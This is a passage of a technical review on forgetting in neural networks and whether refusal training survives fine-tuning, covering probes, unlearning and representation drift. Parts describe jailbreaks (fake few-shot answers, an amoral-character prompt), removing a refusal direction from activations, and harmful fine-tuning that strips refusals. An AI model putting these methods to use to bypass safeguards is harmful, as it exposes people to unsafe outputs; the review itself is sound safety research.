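Suppose a network has stored a few examples of cats and dogs from an old task, and now represents every stored cat as (1, 0) and every stored dog as (−1, 0). A readout that outputs "cat" whenever the first number is above zero classifies them all correctly. So does a readout that first subtracts half of the second number from the first, because the second number is zero for every stored example. But cats in general vary more than the stored ones. The second readout would score a cat at (1, 3) as 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and label it a dog. Further training on the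 stored examples can't correct this, because they contain no information about the second number. A probe trained on the full set of cats and dogs would find the better boundary.

The features are safer. Lanzillotta and colleagues measure how separable two classes are by the squared distance between their averages divided by their total spread:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂)

In their model of long training, this ratio stays above zero as long as the network has any stored examples. The readout, by contrast, caught up slowly as they stored more examples, and the gap closed only when they kept nearly all the old data. These results don't transfer directly to refusal, which Alssum and colleagues preserved at the output with just 250 stored examples.

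Lanzillotta and colleagues hypothesize that, without replay, forgotten classes behave like classes the network never learned. They tracked the size of each class's average representation along the directions the network was using for its current classes. For old classes, this fell almost to zero soon after the next task began and looked just like the value for classes the network had not yet seen. A trace remained in directions the network was no longer using. According to their theory, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, multiplies this trace by 1 − ηλ each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With their CIFAR-100 settings of η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the trace would halve about every 69,000 steps.

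### Measuring against what training added

The main objection to the survival results comes from Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*. A new readout starts at chance, so everything it can do comes from training on the task. A probe usually starts well above chance, because earlier tasks have already taught the network features that help. It gains less from the new task and so has less to lose. They therefore divide what the network lost by what it had gained:

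relative forgetting = (accuracy after learning − accuracy now) / (accuracy after learning − accuracy before learning)

In an invented example with five classes, output accuracy is 20% before the task, 70% after learning it and 22% after several more tasks. Relative forgetting is 48/50, or 0.96. A probe on the same network scores 58%, 70% and 60% at the same three times, so its relative forgetting is 10/12, or 0.83. Both lost most of what they had gained, although the absolute drops, 48 points and 10, make the features look far more durable than the output.

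Hess and colleagues found this pattern in ResNets trained on 19 tasks, each with five classes of everyday photographs. Apart from the first few tasks, the features lost nearly all they had gained from a task, just as the output did. Gu, Shim and Shkurti (2023) report a related change in *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection*. When they fine-tuned a network on new classes with no protection against forgetting, its representations stopped varying much along the directions that had distinguished the old classes.

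The choice of baseline can reverse the interpretation of a probe result. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports that a network's accuracy on its first task fell to zero while a probe's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 46.8%, which it describes as 76% retention. That figure is 46.8 divided by 61.6, which assumes that all of the probe's accuracy came from training on the first task. If a probe on a network that had never learned the task scored 40% (a hypothetical figure), training would have added 21.6 points, of which only 6.8, or 31%, remained. The same experiment found "retention" of 103% and 104% in the two earliest blocks, where probes scored higher at the end than just after the first task, an increase that memory of the first task can't explain.

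Relative forgetting also has a weakness, because dividing by a small gain magnifies errors. In the invented example, a two-point error in the probe's final score would change the result from 0.83 to 0.67 or 1.0. Comparing directly with a network that never learned the task avoids the division.

### Networks that never learned the task

Hess and colleagues made this comparison by training a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. They then subtracted the second network's probe accuracy on that task from the accuracy of the network that had learned it. Any difference that remains at the end of the sequence reflects knowledge the network couldn't have gained from the other tasks.

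Immediately after each of the first nine tasks, a probe scored 12 to 23 points higher on the network that had trained on the task than on one that had not. By the end of the sequence, the lead was between 0.1 and 2.3 points, with errors large enough that most of the differences may be zero. The average lead fell from about 15 points to 1. A probe could still separate the old classes fairly well, but it could do nearly as well on a network that had never trained on them.

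This also explains why the first tasks seemed to be exceptions. The network starts with random weights, so during the first task it also learns to detect the edges, shapes and textures found in nearly every photograph. These count as gains from the first task, and every later task teaches them again. Relative forgetting for the first task therefore stopped rising after one or two more tasks, which made it look as if the network remembered that task especially well. But its lead over the network that had skipped the first task fell from 23.4 points to 0.1, the smallest remaining lead of the nine.

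The experiments by Ramasesh and Davari are therefore less informative than they appear, because both tested the first task in a sequence, where shared features make up the largest part of the gain, and neither compared the result with a network that had learned only the later tasks.

The task-specific features that the network forgot would also have helped it with other tasks. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and gave a probe the features of all the copies together, so that nothing was forgotten. Excluding the first task's contribution, the combined features improved a probe on a completely new task by 27.4%, compared with 9.3% for the ordinary network.

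All of their tasks involved telling apart everyday photographs, though, so the tasks overlapped heavily. If the tasks were less closely related, the network that skipped one would have fewer chances to learn the same features from the others, and a high probe score in a network that had trained on it would be better evidence of memory.

### When the training aims at forgetting

In machine unlearning, developers try to make a trained network behave as if it had never seen certain data. This is closer to refusal training than ordinary continual learning is, because it acts on the old behavior directly, while forgetting in continual learning is a side effect. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) tested several unlearning methods by using them to remove the airplane class from ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the unlearned networks with networks retrained without airplanes,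 and trained a probe on each network to recognize all ten classes. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the share of the gap between the retrained and original networks that each unlearned network kept.

| Network | Output accuracy on airplanes | Probe accuracy on airplanes | Share of the gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0% | 45.1% | 0% |
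| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 2% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 47% |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 56% |
| Unlearned with POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 72% |

All four unlearned networks scored zero on airplanes. When probed, the retrained network, which had never trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, scored 45%, and SCRUB's network scored 46%. By this test, SCRUB removed almost everything that training on airplanes had added, while POUR-P hid most of it. Compared only with the 10% that guessing would give, every method would seem to have left a lot behind. Some of the retrained network's 45% may come from pretraining on CIFAR-100, which supplied the starting weights for these networks.

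Relearning gave a different ranking. Yong and colleagues trained the networks on five airplane images and counted the epochs until they recognized 90% of test airplanes. Seven of the ten networks retrained without airplanes reached that level, in 44 to 48 epochs. SSD's networks needed 25 to 35, which fits with the features the probe had found in them. Amnesiac's networks never reached it in three attempts, despite their high probe score. SCRUB's took only four or five epochs but lost all their accuracy on the other classes in the process, so they may have learned little more than to answer "airplane". Evidently, a little training can't always make a network use the features that a probe can read.

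### What this implies for pretraining and refusal

Pretraining a language model resembles training on the first task in these sequences. It starts from random weights, accounts for most of the training, and teaches features of language and the world that almost all later training reuses. Refusal training is more like a small later task, which the model begins with most of the features it needs. If language models behave like Hess and colleagues' networks, pretrained features should mostly survive refusal training, but whatever is specific to refusal could disappear during later fine-tuning.

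Even pretrained features may survive only where later training keeps using them. Training on ordinary conversations will use a model's grammar and general chemistry, but perhaps not its knowledge of how to make a particular poison. Hess and colleagues started with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Its features were a good foundation for the new tasks but quickly lost their generality. They suspect that tasks with only five classes couldn't teach the network such rich features again.

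However, Lanzillotta and colleagues found almost no deep forgetting in pretrained networks, even with very little replay. They used different networks from Hess and colleagues and trained one, a vision transformer, at a tenth of the learning rate. Refusal training usually involves small learning rates too, so it is probably closer to this case.

The objection that surviving features could have come from elsewhere also matters less for harmful compliance than for refusal. Someone trying to extract a harmful answer doesn't care whether the model learned the relevant chemistry from a weapons manual or from textbooks, as long as it can produce the answer. For refusal, we need to know the origin because we are asking whether safety training left behind anything the base model didn't already have. Lee and colleagues' base models already recognized harmful requests almost as well as the aligned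 ones did.

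## Linear probes on models trained to refuse

Researchers have used linear probes to look for three things in models trained to refuse: the content of the refused answers, the model's recognition that a request is harmful, and the direction in its activations that produces a refusal. Probe results for the content are evidence about whether harmful compliance survives refusal training, while results for the other two are mostly evidence about whether refusal survives later fine-tuning.

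### Refused content

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) tested whether probes can recover answers that a model refuses to give. They asked three chat models (two sizes of Gemma 2, and Yi 6B) for numbers such as the average IQ in a country or the share of people in an occupation with a criminal record. The questions covered 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. On average, the models refused 63% of the time.

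To get the numbers the model refused to give, the researchers used two jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. One put five made-up questions and answers before the real question, and the other asked the model to play an amoral character. Separately, they gave the model a harmless sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country, job or person, and recorded its activations at the last token. They then trained a probe to predict the jailbroken answers from these activations. Because the answers were numbers, they used a linear regression as the probe and scored it by the correlation between its predictions and the jailbroken answers on held-out examples.

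The correlation exceeded 0.8 in all three models for the average IQ of a country. For occupations, it was around 0.7 on most questions in the larger Gemma model and sometimes above 0.9, but the correlations were lower in the smaller models. Many of these questions have no reliable answer, so the test compared the probe's output with the answer the model would have given, whether or not that answer was true.

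A high correlation doesn't show that the model stores an IQ for every country. If its jailbroken answers mostly follow national wealth, a probe that detects wealth will predict them well. The model may also make up part of the answer while responding. When Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on activations from the five-example jailbreak itself, the correlation rose by more than 0.1 in nearly every case, and they acknowledge that the jailbreak may lead the model to confabulate. The information that survived refusal training could therefore be ordinary knowledge about countries, which nobody had tried to remove.

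Their transfer test is more informative. They trained a probe to predict the base model's direct answers from its activations, then applied it unchanged to the chat model. For many questions, it predicted the chat model's jailbroken answers about as well as a probe trained on the chat model, so instruction tuning had left the relevant features roughly where they were. Transfer was worse for political leaders and invented people, where the ordinary probes also tended to do badly. The invented people are close to a control for untrained knowledge, because the models had nothing to learn about them. The weak results for invented people suggest that the strong results for countries and jobs reflect something the models had learned.

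Not all of this content was suppressed. The larger Gemma model refused 80% of the questions about the IQ of an occupation, 10% of those about its share of women and none about its annual income. Finding a feature for information the model gives freely is not evidence of suppression. All the answers were also single numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model keeps the knowledge needed for a long set of harmful instructions.

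### Recognition of harmful requests

Studies of whether a model recognizes harm usually report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. If two harmful prompts score 4 and 2 and two harmless ones score 3 and 1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

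Lee and colleagues trained a probe on each of their six aligned models, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They then applied the frozen probe to the same prompts in the same model after fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples had removed nearly all its refusals. Freezing the probe makes this test stricter than the one in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, because a frozen probe works only if the features have stayed roughly in place. That paper found AUROC above 0.97 in late layers, but it trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model, and a new probe can find features wherever they have moved.

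Across six models, four depths and three training runs, the frozen probe's AUROC was between 0.750 and 0.995. The controls make this less impressive.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word counts, with no language model | 0.834–0.846 |
| New probes on three base models | 0.907–0.944 |
| New probes on the aligned versions of those three | 0.946–0.976 |
| Frozen probes on six models after harmful fine-tuning | 0.750–0.995 |

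The word-count classifier uses only which words a prompt contains and how common they are. The frozen probes beat it in 67 of 72 cases, but often by a modest margin. Word counts alone do even better, reaching 0.992, on a popular pairing of harmful requests from AdvBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, so Lee and colleagues took both kinds of prompt from a single dataset.

The base models serve as the control because they were never trained to refuse. AUROC should have fallen to about 0.93, the base models' level, if harmful fine-tuning had erased everything that safety training added to recognition, and stayed near 0.96 if it had erased nothing. A score above 0.9 is almost as likely in either case, so it is weak evidence that refusal training survived.

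The gap between base and aligned models is larger than it looks, because AUROC is compressed near the top of its range. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At one middle layer of Llama 3.1, AUROC was 0.944 for the base model and 0.972 for the aligned one. These correspond to distances of about 2.2 and 2.7, so alignment had increased the separation by a fifth. Whether an attacked model keeps that extra fifth is a good question to ask about the survival of safety training.

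The frozen probe's results can't settle this question, because the main experiment tested the probe on the same prompts it was trained on. Llama has 4,096 activation values at each layer, so with only 400 prompts a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels. The frozen probe may therefore have succeeded partly by memorizing individual prompts. That could explain why it sometimes scored higher on attacked models than new probes scored on unseen prompts in aligned models. In a further test on Llama with separate prompts, the frozen probe's AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for word counts. Measuring the extra fifth would require training new probes on the base, aligned and attacked versions of a model and testing them all on the same unseen prompts.

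### The shift that AUROC misses

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same when they all shift by the same amount. Suppose a probe classifies a prompt as harmful if it scores above zero. Before fine-tuning, harmful prompts score 1, 2 and 3, and harmless ones −3, −2 and −1. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 4, the harmful prompts score −3, −2 and −1, and the harmless ones −7, −6 and −5. Every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one, so AUROC is still 1. But the probe now classifies all six prompts as harmless, and its accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50%.

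Lee and colleagues found such shifts in most of their attacked models. With its original threshold, the frozen probe was at most 60% accurate in 49 of the 72 cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower where the average score had moved further (rank correlation −0.80), and at some depths the probe labeled almost every prompt harmless. Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts alone helped only partly, raising average accuracy on unseen prompts in Llama from 60% to 71%.

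Suppression might produce this kind of shift. If a model refuses whenever some internal score crosses a threshold, a shift in that score could stop it from refusing even though harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones. However, the probe's threshold is not the one the model uses, and harmful fine-tuning also changes the later layers that turn these activations into a reply. The shift makes suppression more plausible but is not a test of it.

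### Harm and the appearance of harm

A probe will use any cue that separates its training examples, and harmful prompts in public datasets tend to have similar wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on prompts from familiar datasets, but simple classifiers based on words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. The probes did very badly on unfamiliar datasets. One trained on Llama 3.1 identified only 7.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

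The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while preserving its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the same prompts to remove the typical phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing. The models may still have a better representation of harm, since the probes could fit their training data largely by phrasing.

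*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) makes this shortcut harder by training probes on XSTest, in which harmless and harmful prompts share the same alarming words. For example, one prompt asks "How can I kill a Python process?" and another asks the same about a person. On prompt types held out from training, the best text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, while probes on four base models reached 0.878 to 0.931. The base models must therefore represent something about harm beyond the words, although nobody had trained them to refuse.

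The probes still partly detect the appearance of harm. Tsatsos tested the same probes on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a test with only ordinary instructions as harmless examples would have missed the problem.

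He mainly tested whether a probe trained on a base model still works on models derived from it. For each base model, he tested the developer's chat version and a distilled version, which DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Without retraining, the probe's AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a 30° rotation preserves cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation, so a rotation of this size need not lower AUROC much. Thirty-eight directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as prompt length, rotated by similar amounts under distillation.

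In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, new probes on the aligned chat models scored 0.016 to 0.052 higher on XSTest than probes on the base models. New probes on the distilled models also scored 0.003 to 0.026 higher, although distillation was aimed at reasoning, not refusal. Some of the chat models' improvement may therefore come from further training in general.

Distillation also moved the scores relative to the threshold, even though it was not an attack on refusal. The base probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful on the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% before distillation, although their AUROC barely changed.

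### The refusal direction

Models, then, learn to recognize harm mostly during pretraining, but the direction in their activations that produces refusals seems to have a different origin. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, computed this direction by averaging a model's activations over 128 harmful requests and subtracting the average over 128 harmless ones. They chose the layer and token position where the direction most affected refusal.

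They changed behavior with this direction in two ways. Adding it to the activations for harmless requests should make a model refuse them. Removing it from the activations for harmful requests should make the model answer. If r is the direction, scaled to length one, and h is the activation vector, removal replaces h with

h − r (r · h)

which leaves nothing of h along r. The researchers did this at every layer, with either the trained model's own direction or the one from its base model. A reply counted as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't".

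| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Refuses harmless requests with own direction added | With base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised examples only | 99% | 79% | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

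The base model's refusal direction had very little effect in Llama Instruct and Gemma. But adding it made the version of Llama trained only on supervised examples refuse 85% of harmless requests, and removing it from the small Qwen model eliminated most refusals. Du and colleagues also tested a truthfulness direction, built in much the same way from true and false statements. The base model's truthfulness direction steered the trained models about as well as their own did, so directions can carry over from base models, but the refusal direction mostly didn't.

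The failure to transfer may partly reflect a poor measurement of what little refusal the base model had. Llama's base version refused 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own refusal direction only lowered this to 17%.

Tsatsos and Du and colleagues probably measured different things, which may be why these results differ from the modest rotations that Tsatsos found. Both studies subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, but Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the bare request, while Du and colleagues used chat formatting and looked for the position with the most control over refusal. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the end of the request tracked harmfulness and the end of the formatted prompt tracked refusal. Recognition of harmful requests probably carries over from the base model, while the control of refusal largely develops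 afterward.

How refusal develops also seems to depend on the training. Removing the refusal direction taken from the supervised-only Llama reduced refusals in Llama Instruct from 98% to 36%. Removing Instruct's own direction reduced them much more. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* likewise found that the training method changes how a model computes refusal.

The refusal direction is therefore a better place than recognition to look for what safety training added, but it needs the same comparison with the base model. Du and colleagues describe earlier work by Kissane and colleagues in which a chat model's refusal direction could be transferred to a base model, which had never had refusal training. So if adding the original model's refusal direction to an attacked model's activations makes it refuse again, that doesn't establish that the attacked model's own mechanism for refusal survived. A better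 test would check whether the attacked model still produces that direction by itself when it reads a harmful request, and does so more than its base model does.

### Decodable and used

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds, and sometimes the probe has learned most of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure the probe's own contribution. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing about English would lead ELMo to represent these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorizing them.

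A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a nonsense task. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were nearly equal on the real task, but the larger one did almost as well on the control. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one.

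The design of the control matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task rewards pure memorization, because each word has only one tag, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. A control can also target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines states along a model's chain of reasoning, where a probe might rely only on a state's position, so the paper ties its control labels to position. For harmful requests, the obvious shortcut is vocabulary, so word counts are a useful comparison.

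Even a probe that passes every such control shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behavior changes, as Du and colleagues did. Activation patching, a related method, copies activations from one run of a model into another.

*Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping team, shows that a direction in a model's activations can separate harmful from harmless prompts very well and still have little to do with whether the model refuses. In each of four main models, a linear probe could tell the two kinds of prompt apart with 90% to 96% accuracy. The researchers then took six models and removed single directions that separated the prompts. Removing a random direction for comparison left refusal close to its usual rate, so disturbing the activations was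 not enough by itself to stop refusal. Removing at least one of the chosen directions clearly reduced refusal in four of the six models, but the direction that worked differed from model to model.

The interventions in *Skin-Deep* did not clearly reduce refusals in two models, Gemma 2 9B and a version of Mistral, and these failures are harder to interpret than the successes. In the other study by Lee and colleagues, that version of Mistral refused only 16% to 18% of harmful requests before any intervention, so there was little refusal to remove. For Gemma, *Skin-Deep* removed each direction at one layer, whereas Du and colleagues removed theirs at every layer and reduced refusals from 98% to zero. Gemma's refusals probably do depend on such a direction, and the single-layer intervention was too weak or in the wrong place to show it.

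The evidence that models use the information they refuse to discuss is only correlational. Shrivastava and Holtzman asked the chat models to compare thousands of pairs, such as which of two occupations has the higher average IQ, and turned the choices into a ranking. In the larger Gemma model, the rankings of occupations by IQ and by share of women each had a correlation above 0.7 with the probe's predictions. They conclude that the model actively uses the information. But they needed a jailbreak to get these comparisons too, so the results don't show that the information affects the model's ordinary behavior. Gemma also refused to discuss the share of women only 10% of the time. And the probe and the comparisons could both depend on something else, such as how much education a job requires. A more direct test would be to push the activations along the probe's direction and check whether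 the model's choices changed.

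## Representation drift: outputs change quickly and features slowly

Testing a probe before and after new training shows which features a network has kept so far, but not how long they will last. Features that are intact after 100 steps might be gone after 10,000. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee, Saxe and Sclocchi tracked both a network's outputs and its features through very long fine-tuning runs. The network stopped producing a behavior early on, but the features behind it lasted far longer, though not forever.

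### A grammar with deleted rules

They used an artificial grammar so they would know exactly which features the network needed. Each sequence starts from one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and so on for four rounds. The resulting 16 symbols are the tokens the network sees. In the main experiment, every symbol at every level has six possible pairs, which are synonyms because they stand for the same symbol. Each pair at a given level stands for only one symbol, so anyone who knows the rules can work backward from the tokens to the symbols that produced them.

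The researchers trained a small transformer (12.6 million parameters) for a million steps to predict the next token in such sequences. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the remaining three. They added no explicit penalty for using the deleted rules.

To measure behavior, Luo, Lee and colleagues had the network write sequences, parsed these with the original grammar and counted how often a deleted rule appeared. The rate started at about one half and fell to nearly zero at every level. Rules at the lowest level disappeared first and those at the top last, in a time roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol and ℓ is the level. With three rules kept, each level takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below. They attribute this to the weak statistical link between a high-level rule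 and any single token, which also makes the training signal for changing the rule weak. Their derivation holds only for the lowest level, and they leave open why the formula also fits the others.

To measure features, the researchers took a sequence, swapped one rule for a deleted synonym and compared the network's activations near the end of the two versions. A similarity close to 1 means that the network represents the synonyms alike. For reference, they also measured the similarity after swapping in a different symbol, which changes what the sequence stands for. The similarity for deleted synonyms stayed close to 1 long after the network had stopped producing them, and began to fall toward the reference only after orders of magnitude more steps.

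During that long interval, the network could still use the knowledge it had kept. When the context contained deleted rules but the continuation did not, the network predicted the continuation nearly as well as the grammar allows.

So the network retained comprehension of the deleted rules, as a speaker can still understand a word they have stopped using. This is a weaker ability than producing the old behavior on demand. In another test, researchers gave the network the first half of a sequence, with deleted rules at about half its nodes, and the network wrote the second half almost entirely with the allowed rules. Old behavior in the context did not bring that behavior back, whereas aligned language models often continue a harmful answer once it has begun.

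### Steady push and random drift

Luo, Lee and colleagues attribute the fast change in outputs and the slow change in features to different causes. The average gradient consistently pushes the weights away from the deleted rules, which changes the outputs. But each step uses a random batch of 128 sequences, whose gradient differs a little from the average. These differences mostly cancel, but they still make the weights wander, which eventually damages the features.

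Adam, the optimizer they used, rescales its updates so that each weight moves by about the learning rate η at every step, however large the gradient is. After t steps, a steady push has moved a weight by about ηt, but random steps have moved it by only about η√t. The time needed to cover a distance D is therefore

steady push: t ≈ D / η

random drift: t ≈ (D / η)²

Suppose that at some learning rate, a behavior disappears after 100 steps and its features disappear after 10,000. At a tenth of that rate, the behavior would disappear after 1,000 steps and the features after 1,000,000. The features would then last 1,000 times as long as the behavior, instead of 100 times.

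The researchers checked this at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate η lined up the generation curves, and multiplying it by η² lined up the similarity curves. Late in training, the weights' distance from their pretrained values also grew as √t, as in a random walk.

To separate the causes more directly, another test changed the loss to ignore any wrong token that the network already rated far below its top choice. This removed the push against the deleted rules once the network rated their tokens low enough. The use of deleted rules then leveled off at a small value, but the similarity fell along the same curve as before, so continued suppression isn't what destroys the features.

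Other settings changed how long the features lasted without changing the suppression. Weight decay with strength λ pulls the weights toward zero over about 1/(ηλ) steps, and when that time was shorter than the drift time, the features disappeared sooner. Pulling the weights toward their pretrained values made the features last longer, and a strong enough pull preserved them for the whole run. The outputs changed on the same schedule in both cases, so suppressing the deleted rules must have required only a small move away from the pretrained weights.

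The runs lasted up to 10 million steps, ten times as long as pretraining. Developers usually fine-tune for a small fraction of the length of pretraining, so if language models behaved like this network, most fine-tuning would end long before the features drifted away.

### Relearning the deleted rules

If the features survive, the network should relearn the deleted rules quickly. Luo, Lee and colleagues retrained it on the full grammar from many points during fine-tuning and counted the steps until it used the deleted rules about as often as before. For comparison, they trained the same network from random weights.

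When relearning started after the suppression but before the features had faded, the network relearned the upper three levels faster than a fresh network learned them, with the largest advantage at the top. When relearning started at the latest point, the network relearned only the top level faster. The lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because a fresh network learns it in very few steps, while the fine-tuned network first has to undo the suppression.

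Relearning also slowed while probes could still read the features almost perfectly, because continued fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove erasure. Fast relearning is also weaker evidence than it seems, since the fresh network had to learn the kept rules as well. A network trained only on the kept rules would have been a fairer control. The relearning results also come from a single run.

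### Forgetting French

An experiment with natural language includes the fairer control. The researchers trained a transformer with 34 million parameters for 100,000 steps on documents that switched between English and French from sentence to sentence, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French largely disappeared from its output well before step 100 of fine-tuning. To measure features, they compared the activations for French sentences with those for the same sentences with most of the words shuffled. The two sets of activations became much more alike after about 100 steps, which suggests that the model was losing information about what the sentences meant.

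They then retrained the model on both languages. When it had trained on English for only 100 steps, it recovered French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it relearned French almost as slowly as a model pretrained only on English, so the longer training had nearly erased its French.

The English-only model learned French faster than a model with random weights, because knowing English helps with learning French. If Luo, Lee and colleagues had compared the fine-tuned model only with the random-weight model, they might have concluded that much of its French had survived.

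Features were also lost much faster here than in the grammar, since 1,000 steps is only 1% of pretraining. Weight decay was probably not the reason, because at the settings used (η = 0.00006 and λ = 0.1) it would act over about 170,000 steps, and runs without it showed the same pattern. English paired with Turkish showed the same pattern too. The features still outlast the behavior, but the difference in steps can be small.

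The results are weakest for the largest models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on Python files they rewrote in a single style, for example with every indent converted to four spaces. They report a similar separation between outputs and features only "in limited cases".

### Facts that return

In the experiment where old facts collapsed and then partly returned, Palit and colleagues first taught a transformer facts such as the employers and birthplaces of two groups of 2,000 invented people. For each question, group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A's facts collapsed, while recall of B's stayed mostly intact. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly in both groups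 instead of collapsing.

At the lowest point, the model gave the right answer for only 12% of A's facts. When asked for a birthplace, for example, it typically named a city from B's half. But for 86% of A's facts, it still ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half.

The shared shift behind the collapse arises because questions of the same kind produce similar activations, whoever they are about. Learning that the new answers all come from B's half therefore moves the activations for people in A too. In a simplified model, each old hidden state h moves as

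dh/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error gradient on the new facts and α measures how much the inputs for different facts overlap. With no overlap there is no shared shift, and with answers from both halves the errors largely cancel.

The recovery depends on normalization, a step in transformers that rescales activations to a standard size. For example, a hidden state might have a shared part of 0 and an individual part of 1, which identifies the fact. Shifting the shared part by 3 gives (3, 1), and rescaling that to length 1 gives (0.95, 0.32). The individual part shrinks by about two thirds, even though the shift changed only the shared part.

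At first this helps the model with the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once it has learned the new facts one by one, the large shift drowns out what it has learned, and training starts to undo it. In the simplified model, the size of the shift, s, grows at a rate proportional to

σ γ_shared − s γ_individual

where σ is the size of the individual part, and each γ measures how much that part favors the right new answer over the model's current predictions. At first γ_individual is negative, so the shift grows. Later γ_shared is near zero and γ_individual is positive, so the shift shrinks and A's facts reappear. When the researchers removed normalization from the simplified model, the facts never came back.

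They tested the account in OLMo 2, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, it recalled 87% of 422 real facts. They fine-tuned it either on invented people with randomly assigned answers or on real products and their manufacturers. They then subtracted the strongest single direction from the total change in each weight matrix. As a control, they instead subtracted a random direction of the same size.

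| New facts | Steps | Old facts recalled | Strongest direction removed | Random direction removed | New facts recalled | Strongest direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

Removing the strongest direction restored most of the lost recall of the old facts. It also removed some of the new facts, but it seems to have done more than undo part of the training. When ordinary training on real products had reached 34% recall of the new facts, the model recalled 73% of the old ones. An edited model with the same recall of the new facts recalled 88% of the old ones.

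Recall recovered on its own only for the facts about invented people. Palit and colleagues think the product facts did not recover because a product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and training never removes it. But the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

### Do the two accounts agree?

A large shift in the activations could be consistent with the nearly unchanged features in the grammar experiment, because that experiment's similarity measure subtracts the average activation at each checkpoint. A shift shared by all the inputs would cancel out, so the network could have shifted in much the same way and still scored close to 1.

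The papers differ more on why features slowly change. Luo, Lee and colleagues attribute the eventual loss of features to random noise, whereas Palit and colleagues find that each old fact drifts toward the answers of the new facts it most resembles. In the equations for this drift, the learning rate only rescales time, so a tenth of the rate would make the drift take ten times as long, not a hundred times. How much a low learning rate protects features therefore depends on which cause dominates.

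### Features that fade or overlap

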